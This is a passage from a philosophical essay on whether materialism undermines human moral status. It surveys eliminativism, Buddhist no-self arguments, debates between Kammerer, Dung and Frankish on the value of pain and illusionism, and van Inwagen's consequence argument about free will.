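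A materialist who thinks that physics fixes everything about a person can't defend the existence of people in this way. If she accepts Merricks's argument about baseballs, she may have to conclude that people, like baseballs, don't exist. She would do better to reject the argument. A ball and its atoms can both cause a window to break, just as a football team and its players can both win a match.

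Neither philosopher's view removes any ground for the moral status of humans. Van Inwagen's view suggests an odd answer to the argument from materialism, that nobody can wrong a machine because there are no machines. But if Emma, the imaginary brain emulation, could think, his reason for believing that he exists would also be a reason for believing that she does. He would then have to give up the claim that only living things have parts.

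### Doing without beliefs and desires

Paul Churchland accepts that there are human beings but doubts that they have beliefs and desires. People ordinarily explain one another's behaviour by saying, for example, that someone went to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one inside. Philosophers call this folk psychology. Churchland thinks that it is a theory and that it is false.

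The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several arguments by Paul and Patricia Churchland against the existence of beliefs. Folk psychology, which explains behavior by beliefs and desires, has made little progress and doesn't explain dreams, memory, learning or mental illness. Folk physics and folk biology turned out to be badly wrong, and the mind is a harder subject, so it would be surprising if folk psychology were right. Beliefs also seem to be structured like sentences, since believing that the dog bit the man differs from believing that the man bit the dog, but Patricia Churchland sees nothing like a sentence in the brain.

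Defenders of folk psychology reply that an incomplete theory need not be false, and that a belief need not resemble a sentence inside the head. They also point out that folk psychology works. If a friend says she will catch the 8.15 train, we can usually find her on the platform at 8.10, which no neuroscientist could have predicted from a scan. The Churchlands answer that false theories often look successful until a better one is found. That is true, but it is a reason to be cautious about folk psychology rather than to think there are no beliefs.

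Many critics argue that eliminativists refute themselves, because anyone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs presumably believes it, so there is at least one belief. Eliminativists reply that "there are no beliefs" is not a contradiction, and that the critics rely on folk psychology's assumption that asserting something requires believing it. *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism* (Tümkaya, 2022) repeats a parody of the objection. Two centuries ago, a vitalist, who thought that a special force kept things alive, could have told an opponent who denied this that if the opponent were right, he would be dead.

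Paul Boghossian gives a version of the objection that is harder to answer. He argues that the usual reasons for denying that beliefs are about anything apply equally to sentences. If no sentence is about anything, it is unclear how folk psychology could be false or eliminativism true. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that eliminativists can reject the account of meaning that Boghossian relies on. Eliminativists would then need another account, and Devitt and Rey think the difficulty of finding one makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

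The parody shows that the simple objection fails as a proof. But biologists eventually explained life without appealing to a vital force, whereas nobody has yet explained, without appealing to beliefs, what it is to assert a theory. Tümkaya concedes that critics are right to ask for a new vocabulary, and claims only that eliminativists have not reached a dead end.

Tümkaya also interprets eliminativism more mildly, as a call to free scientific psychology from everyday categories. The Churchlands have said that "revisionary materialism" would be a more accurate name. Tümkaya even writes that beliefs, as commonly understood, are brain states. This interpretation is easier to defend, but it revises our understanding of beliefs without denying that they exist, much as chemists discovered the structure of water without concluding that there was no water.

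If beliefs and desires did not exist, neither wanting things nor acting on reasons could give anyone moral status. Nobody would want anything, and nobody could act on a reason, since that requires believing something. There would also be no consent, and none of the autonomy on which Pinker and Macklin rely. Jerry Fodor wrote that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

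Sentience could remain, since a burned infant is in agony whichever theory of belief is true. Illusionism, the view that experience lacks the felt properties it seems to have, is a separate claim. Membership of the human species and being somebody's child would also remain.

A theory that replaced folk psychology would probably still need something like the concept of agency. A patient who signs a consent form differs in some way from one who shakes her head and walks out. A theory that couldn't describe this difference would be useless for predicting what patients do, and if it could describe it, a surgeon would still have something to respect. Neuroscience alone would not imply that the surgeon should ignore it. Tümkaya notes that Patricia Churchland denies that one can deduce what ought to be done from what is the case.

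### Persons in the eye of the beholder

Unger attributed the problem with persons to a word, whereas Farah and Heberlein (2007), in *Personhood and Neuroscience*, attribute it to the brain. They point out that nobody has found a criterion of personhood that is both precise and non-arbitrary. The ethicist Joseph Fletcher proposed that humans with an IQ below 20 are definitely not persons and that those below 40 might not be. These cutoffs are precise but arbitrary, since nothing special happens at 20 or 40. Replacing IQ with a measure of brain function doesn't help, because someone who lost the relevant neurons one at a time would lose her abilities gradually.

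Farah and Heberlein suggest that people believe in a sharp division between persons and things because the brain has a separate network for representing people. Some patients with brain damage cannot recognise faces but can recognise equally difficult objects, while others have the reverse problem. In one experiment, volunteers played rock-paper-scissors against a computer that chose at random. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when they believed their opponent was human.

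The network also responds when people know that nobody is there. Parts of it respond to stick figures and to films of triangles and circles that seem to chase one another. Some of its development seems to be innate. Babies less than half an hour old follow face-like patterns with their eyes more than other patterns, and a boy whose brain was damaged in the face area on his first day of life never learned to recognise faces.

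Farah and Heberlein explain how a separate network could mislead us by imagining a brain with a special system for red. Its owner could see that red shades gradually into orange, but would still feel that some things had redness and others completely lacked it. They call personhood "a kind of illusion", like the grey spots people see at the crossings of a white grid on a black background. They think the idea is less mistaken than phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, because some things clearly have minds like ours and others have none.

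The evidence shows that people sometimes see persons where there are none, and it may explain why the boundary between persons and other things seems sharper than it is. It doesn't show that there are no persons. People can be wrong about some cases and right about others, and a distinction can be real without a sharp boundary, like the one between day and night.

Farah and Heberlein cast doubt on using personhood as a threshold for moral status. They recommend asking how much capacity a being has for intelligence, self-awareness and the like, and what interests it has as a result. On this approach, sentience, interests and rational agency can still matter, but by degrees. That makes Arneson's objection to equal status among humans even harder to answer. They admit that ranking these capacities brings back many of the old problems. They also want people to keep seeing persons, partly because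 doing so makes drivers brake at the first glimpse of a human shape.

### Suffering without an owner

Many Buddhist philosophers have denied that persons are ultimately real, and some have concluded that people should care about more suffering than they usually do. These philosophers generally believed in rebirth and counted mental events among the basic things in the world, so they were not materialists.

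Vasubandhu, who lived in India in the fourth or fifth century, proposed that a thing is real only by convention if the idea of it disappears once the thing is broken into its parts. By this test, a clay pot is real only by convention, and so is a person, who is a collection of bodily and mental elements. The basic items that remain after the analysis are called dharmas. Hidalgo follows the contemporary philosopher Mark Siderits in interpreting dharmas as particular instances of properties, such as wetness, heat or painfulness.

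In Hidalgo's simplified version of the argument against wholes, a whole can't be identical to its parts, because it is one thing and they are many. If it is distinct from them but gets all its properties from them, there seems to be no need to believe in it. This last step is doubtful. The argument may show that a person depends entirely on her parts, but a thing can depend on other things and still exist.

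Siderits regards persons as useful fictions. Someone who thinks of a later set of bodily and mental events as "me" is more likely to go to the dentist, and holding people responsible discourages crime. On this view it is conventionally true that we exist, so Hidalgo thinks Parfit was wrong to dismiss the Buddhist view as simply denying that we exist. But according to Siderits, the convention is useful only because it is ultimately true that pain is bad.

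The eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva drew the moral conclusion in his *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide for those who seek awakening for the sake of all beings. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is a series or collection, and such things are no more real than a queue or an army.
2. So suffering has no real owner, and nothing ultimately makes one pain mine and another yours.
3. Everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented.
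4. So all suffering should be prevented, wherever it occurs.

Śāntideva also appeals to what people already do. They use their hands to protect their feet, even though the foot's pain is not the hand's, and they provide for their own futures, although on his view the being who benefits will not strictly be the same one.

An egoist will object to line 3, because he accepts only that *his* suffering should be prevented. If he came to believe that he had no self, he might stop caring about his own pain instead of starting to care about other people's. Śāntideva needs the further premise that pain is bad because of what it is like, whoever has it. Utilitarians accept this premise and reach much the same conclusion without denying that persons exist. Still, denying that persons exist takes away the egoist's usual reason for treating his own pain as special.

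Paul Williams, a British scholar of Buddhism, objected in *Altruism and Reality* (1998) that pain without someone in pain makes no more sense than a limp without someone limping. Anyone who wants to relieve pain also has to know who is in pain and what would help them. Śāntideva could accept persons as conventions, but that would also restore the distinction between my pain and yours, which the egoist can use to justify putting their own pain first.

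Siderits replied in 2000 by separating the two levels of truth. Patients exist conventionally, so a doctor can ask one of them which leg hurts, but ultimately there are only pains and other events, connected by cause and effect. The egoist can't use the convention to justify ignoring other people's suffering, because its purpose is to reduce suffering. Hidalgo's account also provides an answer to Williams. If painfulness is one of the basic items that remain after analysis, it no more needs an owner than heat does.

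This clears Śāntideva of contradicting himself, but it won't convince anyone who finds the idea of an unowned pain unintelligible. His conclusion might be true even if Williams is right. Perhaps every pain needs a subject, such as a living body, but is equally bad whichever subject has it.

Materialists will find it harder to use the Buddhist argument. Hidalgo takes painfulness to be simple, so he can say that pain matters. If pain is a brain process, it has a vast number of parts, and the idea of it seems to disappear under analysis just as the idea of a pot does. By Vasubandhu's test, pain would then be merely conventional too, and there would be no ultimate fact about its badness to justify any convention. To hold that pain matters, a materialist has to allow that some organised wholes or patterns are real enough to matter. If she allows this for pains, she can't exclude persons just because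 they have parts.

### What happens to rights

Hidalgo accepts that his view leaves no ultimate place for rights. Rights belong to persons, as do claims to have a promise kept or to receive special care from a friend. If persons are not ultimately real, he argues, only impersonal reasons remain, such as reasons to reduce pain and promote pleasure. He grants that his argument for this sweeping conclusion is brief.

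Suppose doctors could find a cure for a painful disease by experimenting on an unwilling patient. If the patient has a right not to be used in this way, the benefit to others doesn't settle the matter. But if there are pains and no persons, the pain of the experiment may simply be outweighed by a larger amount of pain elsewhere. Or suppose someone painlessly kills a hermit in his sleep and arranges for an equally contented hermit to take his place. Hidalgo allows that a death can make the world impersonally worse, but this one apparently would not. Most people would still say that the murderer had wronged the first hermit, whatever the effect on total well-being.

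A Buddhist reductionist can defend rights as useful conventions. For example, hospitals have a good reason to require consent, because patients who trust their doctors suffer less. Hidalgo notes that consequentialists have long defended ordinary moral rules in this way. But a right that exists because it is useful no longer holds if it stops being useful, and intrinsic moral status is not supposed to depend on usefulness.

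Someone who denies that persons ultimately exist must accept that, at the ultimate level, persons have no intrinsic moral status. She can still hold that torture matters, because the suffering is just as bad and there is just as much reason to stop it, although nobody has a claim on her to stop it.

This loss comes from eliminating persons, and a materialist who thinks persons exist can still hold that they have rights. Parfit believed, however, that even on his milder view the boundaries between lives matter less morally. If he was right, it may be somewhat easier to justify burdening one person to benefit another.

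## Whether pain still matters if it is only a brain process

Many replies to the argument from materialism rely on pain. Whatever people turn out to be, a person being tortured is in agony, and her agony seems to give everyone a reason to stop the torturer. In *Ethics without sentience*, François Kammerer (2022), himself a materialist, argues that materialists can't take this for granted. He concludes that the way pain feels probably lacks the special moral importance that almost everyone gives it, though he doesn't conclude that torture is acceptable or that nobody matters.

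### Felt pain and its unfelt counterpart

Someone who burns her hand can tell that the pain is bad by attending to it, without any moral theory. The belief that pain is bad therefore looks more secure than almost any other moral belief. People can be confident about value and still be wrong. Most ancient Greeks seem to have thought that slavery was not bad in itself, and Kant thought masturbation was very bad. It is much harder to imagine that a person in agony is wrong to think that agony is bad. The pain also seems bad in itself, not only because it leaves bad memories. If it is bad because of how it feels, the same feeling should be bad in anyone else.

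Kammerer shows how much feeling seems to matter by comparing felt pain with the most similar unfelt state. People worry a great deal about pain during surgery. A patient under anaesthetic feels none, but her brain may still enter states close to those of pain, which one might call subliminal pain. If we were certain that she felt nothing, he writes, these states would be "a matter of curiosity, not of deep worry". Likewise, boiling a lobster alive seems dreadful if lobsters can feel it, but much less serious if they can't.

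A patient under general anaesthetic feels no pain, but she also isn't frightened and doesn't want anything to stop, so the surgical case doesn't quite isolate the feeling of pain. Someone who thinks pain is bad because people desperately want it to end can explain the value of anaesthetics as well as someone who thinks it is bad because of how it feels.

### Two ways to be a materialist about feeling

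Kammerer thinks a materialist has to accept one of two views of phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. Illusionists think it only seems to exist. If they are right, nothing is sentient in the strict sense, so sentience can't give anybody moral status. Reductive materialists think phenomenal consciousness exists and is a physical process. But according to Kammerer, they have to admit that it is very different from how it seems when people attend to their own experiences. A pain seems simple, and the person feeling it seems to know it immediately and completely, but a pattern of activity in millions of cells is neither simple nor immediately known.

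A reductive materialist could resist this step. Water doesn't look like a collection of molecules, but it doesn't look as if it *isn't* one either, so we don't think our eyes deceive us about water. Perhaps pain, likewise, seems neither physical nor non-physical. Introspection would then be incomplete but not misleading, and Kammerer's argument requires it to be misleading. His evidence is the strength of the intuitions against materialism. Many people find it incredible that agony could be nothing more than cells firing, whereas hardly anyone finds it incredible that water is H₂O. This is a reason to suspect introspection, but not proof, since people might have picked up the intuition from their culture instead.

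In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia thinks a physicalist has to be an illusionist because there is no tenable position in between, though he rejects physicalism himself. Kammerer leaves open whether a physicalist has to be an illusionist, and argues that the moral result is much the same either way. He gives two arguments against the special importance of phenomenal consciousness in the case where it exists but is unlike what it seems. One concerns which creatures have it, and the other how anyone knows that it matters.

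### Where feeling begins and ends

Kammerer's argument from indeterminacy runs as follows.

1. If nothing fits the picture of experience that people get from introspection, "phenomenal consciousness" can't refer to whatever fits that picture.
2. So it must refer to the physical process that best matches the occasions on which people judge, by introspection, that they are having an experience.
3. Other animals, and perhaps some machines, have processes that resemble this human one in some ways and differ from it in others.
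4. Nothing determines how much resemblance is enough, or of which kind, so in many cases there is no fact about whether a creature is conscious.
5. Moral status can't be indeterminate in so many cases, or our moral decisions would be arbitrary.
6. So phenomenal consciousness can't be what gives creatures a special moral status.

According to line 4, even someone who knew everything about a lobster's brain would still have to decide whether to call the lobster conscious, much as one might have to decide whether to call a large pond a lake.

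The philosopher David Papineau made a version of this point in 2002, and *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Birch 2022) develops it. Suppose a mental state is conscious when it enters a "global workspace", a system that makes information available to many parts of the mind at once, such as those for memory and speech. In humans, this functional property always occurs with a certain kind of activity in the cortex. When people notice that they are conscious, both properties are present, and their concept of consciousness doesn't determine which one it refers to. But a bird or an octopus might have a global workspace without a mammal's cortex. Papineau concludes that it is indeterminate whether the concept applies to such animals.

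The argument threatens type-B materialists, who accept an explanatory gap because they think nobody could work out what pain feels like from a complete physical description of the brain. But they deny that there is a gap in reality. They think pain is a physical process, and that the gap is only between two ways of thinking about it. Birch explains why this makes reference a problem. The belief that platypuses are mammals that lay eggs helps to make the word "platypus" refer to platypuses. But type-B materialists think that many of our beliefs about the nature of consciousness are false, and that the rest are too thin to determine which physical property we mean.

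Birch worries about the consequences for animals. He describes an experiment in which octopuses injected with acid groomed the injured spot until they got a local anaesthetic, and came to prefer the chamber where they had received it to the one where they had been hurt. The injury clearly mattered to them in some sense. Birch thinks their interests deserve higher priority if they felt the injury than if they merely behaved as though they did. If Papineau is right, there may be no fact about whether they felt it, and so no fact about how much priority they deserve. This casts doubt on whether moral standing depends on consciousness, because it would be odd if an octopus's claim on us depended on how people chose to use a word.

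Birch looks for a policy that would let people act sensibly despite the indeterminacy, but finds a problem with each option. If people may treat octopuses as conscious or not, as long as they are consistent, one arbitrary choice will govern a vast number of later ones. If people must treat octopuses the same as clearly conscious animals, they have no special reason to rescue a clearly conscious animal first. Giving clearly conscious animals extra weight seems more reasonable, but birds that had evolved to philosophise as well as humans do would, by the same reasoning, give extra weight to creatures with brains like their own and count humans among the doubtful cases.

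None of this is a reason to doubt that human beings feel pain. An ordinary adult has both the workspace and the cortex, and the concept of consciousness gets its meaning from cases like hers. At most, the argument gives materialists a reason to doubt that consciousness separates beings that matter from everything else.

### Fuzzy edges

Leonard Dung (2024), in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, replies that materialists don't have to accept so much indeterminacy. They can reject the explanatory gap as well and hold that people already think of consciousness partly in terms of what it does. For example, most people would agree that a creature that reports an object is usually conscious of it, and that a system that looks up all its responses in a huge table is not conscious. Such beliefs could help determine what "consciousness" refers to, just as the description "clear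 liquid that freezes at zero degrees" once helped people pick out water.

Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, answers that these beliefs are either too weak to settle the matter or inconsistent with one another. The example of the look-up table doesn't help us choose between the workspace and the cortex. Other intuitions do favour one or the other, but they conflict. Ned Block imagined the population of China together carrying out all the functions of one brain. Many people are sure this nation would feel nothing, which suggests that consciousness depends on neurons. But many also think a patient would stay conscious if chips gradually replaced her brain, which suggests that consciousness doesn't depend on neurons.

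Dung also thinks that widespread indeterminacy is unlikely because we ordinarily conceive of consciousness as usually either present or absent. Kammerer compares this to the case of a man who often meets someone called Bob. Bob is really a pair of identical twins, Elias and Ernest, who avoid being seen together. The man is certain that Bob is one person, but his certainty doesn't make "Bob" the name of Elias rather than Ernest.

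Kammerer has the stronger argument here. If people's shared beliefs were enough to show what consciousness refers to, philosophers would probably disagree less about which creatures have it. But another of Dung's points is harder to answer. If materialism is true, every plausible ground of moral status will have some borderline cases, because preferences and rationality are also high-level physical properties. Ethics also has borderline cases. Suppose someone ought to give ten dollars a month to charity but is not obliged to give a million. One more cent can hardly abolish the obligation, so it must be indeterminate whether she ought to give certain amounts in between. Borderline cases therefore aren't enough to disqualify consciousness as a ground of moral status. Kammerer's argument requires them to be much more common for consciousness than for its rivals.

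### What introspection can still support

Kammerer's argument from justification applies even if there are no borderline cases of consciousness. Suppose scientists discover which brain process consciousness is, and find that every animal clearly has it or clearly lacks it. We could still ask why that process should have any special value. People were sure that pain was bad because they thought introspection revealed what pain was like. If introspection gives a false picture of pain, they have lost their main reason for being so sure. Kammerer grants that pain could still be bad, but he thinks we should now treat the belief that it is bad because of how it feels as cautiously as any other moral belief.

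Dung replies that introspection can be wrong about some things and right about others. It makes experience seem irreducible to anything physical, which materialists think is false. But people also use it to tell that they are in pain or seeing a red tomato, and materialists agree that they are usually right. He argues that the mistakes all make consciousness look non-physical, which the judgement that pain is bad doesn't do. When a man's foot hurts, he judges roughly that *whatever this is*, it is really bad, and that could be true of a brain process.

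In his 2024 reply, Kammerer argues that extreme confidence is easier to undermine than ordinary confidence. A reader who thinks the Bible contains some accurate history can keep that view after finding a mistake in it, but a reader who believes every word is infallible can't. People's confidence that pain is bad is more like the second reader's. They are this confident partly because they seem to know their pains directly, and this direct knowledge is one of the things a materialist has to call an illusion.

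Kammerer also disputes how Dung divides the good judgements from the mistaken ones. The judgement that felt pain has a special value, which similar unfelt states lack, implies that consciousness is extraordinary. The mistaken judgements imply this too, whereas the judgement that one is in pain and not smelling chocolate does not. Kammerer admits that this won't settle the matter, because people can keep proposing new ways to sort the judgements.

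Part of the disagreement between Dung and Kammerer is only apparent, because they address different claims. Dung argues that conscious experience sometimes matters for its own sake. Kammerer argues against the stronger claim that it matters in a way that the most similar unconscious states do not. He draws a comparison with sexism. People who deny that men have special rights that women lack can still believe that men have rights. Similarly, someone can deny that felt pain has a special importance and still think it important.

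The weaker claim is enough for human moral status. If a woman's pain matters, others owe it to her not to hurt her, even if some unfelt state of an octopus matters just as much. Kammerer's argument shows that a materialist should be less certain than most people are about why pain matters. But people knew that fire burned them long before anyone understood combustion, and a materialist can likewise be less certain why pain matters without being less certain that it does.

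Kammerer would probably say that this reply is too simple, because the feeling was supposed to be part of the evidence that pain is bad as well as an explanation of why it is bad. He suspects that people came to locate value in experience for historical reasons. On his account, they at first saw a cool drink as good in itself and a predator as bad in itself. When philosophers began to doubt that things outside the mind could be good or bad in this way, they moved goodness and badness into pleasure and pain, just as later thinkers moved colours out of objects and into the mind. Even if he is right, this history would not show that the move was a mistake.

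### Whether illusionists deny suffering

Illusionists seem to be in a worse position than reductive materialists. The British philosopher Galen Strawson calls their view "the Denial" and writes that "there is no suffering if the Denial is true". On his reading, illusionists must believe that nobody has ever caused anyone any pain, despite torture, famine and genocide.

Keith Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, replies that he and his opponents disagree about what pain is, not about whether people are in pain. Similarly, when Hippocrates proposed that epilepsy, the "sacred disease", was not a divine affliction, he didn't deny that people had seizures. Frankish suggests identifying pain by example. If somebody punches him on the nose, he enters a state that he dislikes very much, and everyone can agree that this state exists. He thinks it is a complicated set of bodily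 and mental reactions, while his opponents think it also has an irreducibly subjective quality that no outside investigation could reveal.

Strawson objects that when illusionists say consciousness exists, they use the word in a sense that excludes its actual meaning. Frankish answers that Strawson's definition of consciousness is no better than defining epilepsy as a disease sent by the gods. Even if most people once thought of epilepsy that way, they were still talking about seizures and were wrong about their cause. This is a good answer to the charge that illusionists deny suffering, but it leaves open whether suffering, as illusionists describe it, would be as bad as people think.

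Kammerer, also an illusionist, had raised this problem earlier in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* (2020). Kammerer describes a man, Piotr, who wakes every night and for one hour feels the most excruciating pain imaginable. The pain leaves him unable to move or speak, and in the morning he has forgotten it completely. His hour of pain seems terrible because of how it feels, since it affects neither his behaviour nor his later life. Piotr has a "zombie" twin, who is exactly like him physically and functionally but feels nothing. Kammerer allows that the twin's state could also be bad. But if Piotr's feeling is a source of badness that the twin lacks, it would be an amazing coincidence if the two states were equally bad. Illusionists think everybody is in the twin's position, so they have to say whether real pain is as bad as people suppose.

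Frankish thinks the story misleads us because we imagine the two men differently. To imagine Piotr, we recall our own worst pain and tell ourselves that it has an irreducibly subjective quality. To imagine the twin, we just list a few functional states, such as desires and judgements, and this seems less awful. But if illusionism is true, the pain we recalled was a functional state of the same kind as the twin's, so we imagined the same thing both times and added a theory about it only in Piotr's case.

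Frankish then reverses the thought experiment. To imagine the subjective quality alone, we would have to take away all of Piotr's reactions. Piotr would not be tense or frightened, his attention would be free to wander, and he would not want relief or even believe that he was in pain. Frankish can't imagine that such a man would still be in excruciating pain, and he certainly doesn't find this condition worse than having all the reactions without the quality. In his view, pain is bad because it seizes people's attention, disrupts their thinking and makes them desperate for it to stop.

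This is a strong reason to doubt that the badness of pain could lie in a quality separate from every reaction to it, but a weaker reason to think that the reactions would be bad if nobody felt them. Fear and desperation seem to feel like something too, so when Frankish removes them, his opponents will say that he has also removed most of the feeling. He can answer that fear and desperation are also functional states, but his opponents will then ask whether those states would be bad if nobody felt them.

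The philosopher Katalin Balog has a more general worry that is close to the original inference from materialism to worthlessness, although she is a physicalist. She fears that illusionists want us to think of ourselves as intelligent but unfeeling robots, and that this would destroy belief in human worth. Frankish replies that he doesn't want people to stop describing what their experiences are like. He says these descriptions are useful in the same way as folder icons on a computer screen, even though there are no folders inside the machine. People use the descriptions to keep track of something real, which is how much things matter to them.

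### From significance to irreducibility

Someone certain that consciousness has special importance may prefer to give up materialism. Adam Pautz (2017) argues along these lines in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*. Part of his case concerns knowledge rather than ethics. In a well-known thought experiment, a scientist called Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, and she learns what red is like when she comes out and sees something red. In his talk *The Epistemic Value of Conscious Acquaintance*, Pautz adds that she gains an immediate reason to believe that a red thing is there.

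A reductive physicalist has to identify Mary's awareness of red with some physical relation between her and the red thing. For instance, her brain might be in a state that normally occurs only when something red is present. But many slightly different physical relations connect her brain with the thing, and they seem too alike for only one of them to have the importance that awareness has. Pautz calls this the "problem of multiplicity". It doesn't arise if awareness is something beyond these relations. Brian Cutter similarly argues from the moral importance of consciousness against reductive materialism.

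The physicalist can reply that the neighbouring relations are nearly as important as awareness, or that awareness is less special than people think. Kammerer takes roughly the second view about the value of pain. He can also ask how Pautz knows that consciousness is so significant, since the obvious source is introspection, which Kammerer thinks misleads us. But Kammerer's reason for distrusting introspection depends on materialism, which Pautz rejects. Both positions are therefore consistent, and the choice between them depends on whether materialism or the special significance of consciousness has better independent support.

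Birch warns that it would be wishful thinking to reject a theory of the mind just because it has bleak consequences for ethics. This warning applies to someone who merely hopes that consciousness is special, but not to Pautz if he has independent evidence that it is. Anyone persuaded by his argument will probably become a property dualist, but will have no reason to think that humans don't matter, because the argument starts from the premise that their experiences matter.

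### An ethics of desires

Kammerer writes that one can deny the special importance of phenomenal consciousness "without concluding that nothing is significant". He suggests that pain is normally bad because the person or animal in pain wants it to stop, sometimes desperately. Peter Carruthers, in *Sympathy and subjectivity*, had already argued that the most basic kind of mental harm is a thwarted desire, and that animals could deserve sympathy even if their mental states had no felt qualities.

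Kammerer thinks desires avoid both of his arguments. We can define a desire by what it does, such as moving an animal to seek food, and we don't need introspection to understand the definition. Materialism therefore gives us no special reason to think that we have misunderstood what desires are, or that there is no fact about who has them. (The Churchlands' doubts about whether desires exist would be a separate problem.)

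The boundaries of desire may be less clear than this suggests. A bacterium swims towards sugar, but whether it desires the sugar seems to be at least partly a question about what "desire" means. Kammerer accepts that even bacteria might have something like the simplest desires. He puts what Harry Frankfurt called caring at the other extreme. Someone who cares about a thing wants it to flourish and also wants to go on wanting this. Kammerer thinks the more sophisticated kinds of desire matter more, and he advises against looking for another single property that would divide creatures into those that matter and those that don't. But if moral importance can come in degrees along with desire, it might also come in degrees along with consciousness. Frankish proposes this. Instead of asking whether a creature is conscious, he would map in detail what it is sensitive to and how it reacts, and then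 ask how we should care about it.

An ethics of desires would preserve most of what people believe about one another's moral status. A torture victim desperately wants the torture to stop, and a patient wants to decide what surgeons do to her. Infants would count too, because they want food and comfort. Adults also have plans and attachments that last decades, which could explain why killing them is so serious. Those who prefer a Kantian approach could appeal to rational agency instead, as Kammerer allows. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it.

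Other beliefs would have to change. Patients with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report feeling pain but don't mind it, and on this view their pain would not be bad for them. Carruthers has written that people who worry about animals can keep their views. Kammerer disagrees. He argues that many of them care about an animal's pain because they know from their own case how bad pain is, so they would now need another reason. He leaves open what it should be. He can't simply assume that frustrated desires are bad, since this may be obvious partly because frustration feels bad.

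The biggest change would be for beings that want things but feel nothing. *Speciesism & Sentientism* argues that consciousness is important because some animals clearly have interests, while nothing that lacks consciousness clearly does. In *Consciousness ain't all that*, however, Neil Levy (2024) argues that we should take seriously the view that a being counts morally because of its functional properties. He allows that consciousness may be enough to give a being moral value, but thinks it may not be necessary and may add relatively little.

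In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley that will hit either one conscious human or five zombies, who behave like people and may even have desires but have no experience. He would save the human, which suggests that desires aren't the only thing that matters. He is much less sure about choosing between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would save the zombies, because even a small chance that they matter would outweigh the chicken.

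Chalmers also imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. They have goals, such as advancing science, and he thinks killing one would be about as bad as killing a human. If he is right, a being's goals can matter a great deal even if it cannot suffer. He is not convinced that they would matter if the being had no consciousness.

An illusionist can't use the intuition about zombies to show that people matter less than we thought. She believes that people, like zombies, have never had phenomenal consciousness, so if she is sure that her friends matter, she should conclude that something else makes them matter. A reductive materialist can keep the intuition, but has to explain why the physical process she identifies with consciousness makes such a moral difference.

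In human beings, feelings and desires usually go together. A woman under torture is in agony and wants it to end, so the torturer wrongs her whether moral status depends on feelings or on desires. A machine that pursued its own goals but felt nothing could have desires without feelings. People could wrong such a machine by frustrating its desires if desires are enough for moral status, but not if feeling is necessary.

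## Whether law-governed beings can be free, and whether worth depends on it

Kant thought that people have dignity because they are autonomous, not because they have feelings or desires. By autonomy he meant the ability to govern oneself by moral principles that one's own reason recognises. He called it "the ground of the dignity of a human and of every rational nature" (quoted in Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, *Artificial Persons*, 2026).

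If Kant was right, materialism seems to threaten the moral status of human beings. A woman whose every act results from physical causes may seem no more self-governing than a clock. Kant argued in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that even if those causes lay inside her, she would have only the freedom of a turnspit, a device that keeps turning a roast by itself once wound up. He held instead, as Badger notes in *Materialism, Freedom & Ethics*, that the will acts from outside the physical world. A materialist can't accept this, so she has to show either that law-governed beings can be free in the way that matters, or that they can matter without being free.

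### The consequence argument

Suppose Ruth has promised to drive her neighbour to the hospital at seven. When her alarm rings at six, she badly wants to stay in bed, but she gets up because she promised. Most people would say that she could have stayed in bed, and that she deserves some credit for getting up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines determinism as the thesis that earlier conditions and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens. Incompatibilists think determinism rules out free will, and compatibilists disagree. The best-known case for incompatibilism is van Inwagen's consequence argument. If determinism is true and a person, Ruth, gets up, her getting up is a consequence of the laws of nature and the state of the world long before her birth. She has no choice about either, so she seems to have no choice about getting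 up.

Van Inwagen's first version, which Watson (1982) reprints in *Free Will*, concerns a judge who could have spared a criminal by raising his hand. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out a later version that uses the symbol N. "Np" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The symbol □ means "necessarily", → means "if … then", and ⊢ means that what follows it can be inferred. The argument needs two rules:

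- Rule α: □p ⊢ Np. If something is necessarily true, nobody has a choice about it.
- Rule β: Np, N(p → q) ⊢ Nq. If nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether q is true if p is, then nobody has a choice about q.

Rule β is called the transfer principle because it transfers the lack of choice from one truth to another. Let P₀ describe the whole world at some time before people existed, L be all the laws of nature, and P be any truth, for example that Ruth gets up at six.

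1. □((P₀ & L) → P). This follows from determinism.
2. □(P₀ → (L → P)). This is another way of writing line 1.
3. N(P₀ → (L → P)). From line 2, by rule α.
4. NP₀. Nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P). From lines 3 and 4, by rule β.
6. NL. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NP. From lines 5 and 6, by rule β.

So if determinism is true, nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

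Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Rule β is invalid, though it looks undeniable. Together with α, it implies that if nobody has a choice about either of two truths, nobody has a choice about whether both are true. Suppose a coin stays in a drawer all day, though somebody could have tossed it. It didn't land heads and it didn't land tails, and nobody had a choice about either truth, because nobody can make a coin land on a particular side. But somebody did have a choice about whether both were true, because she could have tossed the coin.

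Van Inwagen responded by changing the meaning of N. On his new definition, a truth is "untouchable" if no human being has ever been able to do something such that, if they had done it, the truth might have been false. If someone had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so the counterexample no longer works. Hausmann argues that the revised rule follows from the standard logic of statements about what would have happened. He leaves open whether the past and the laws are untouchable.

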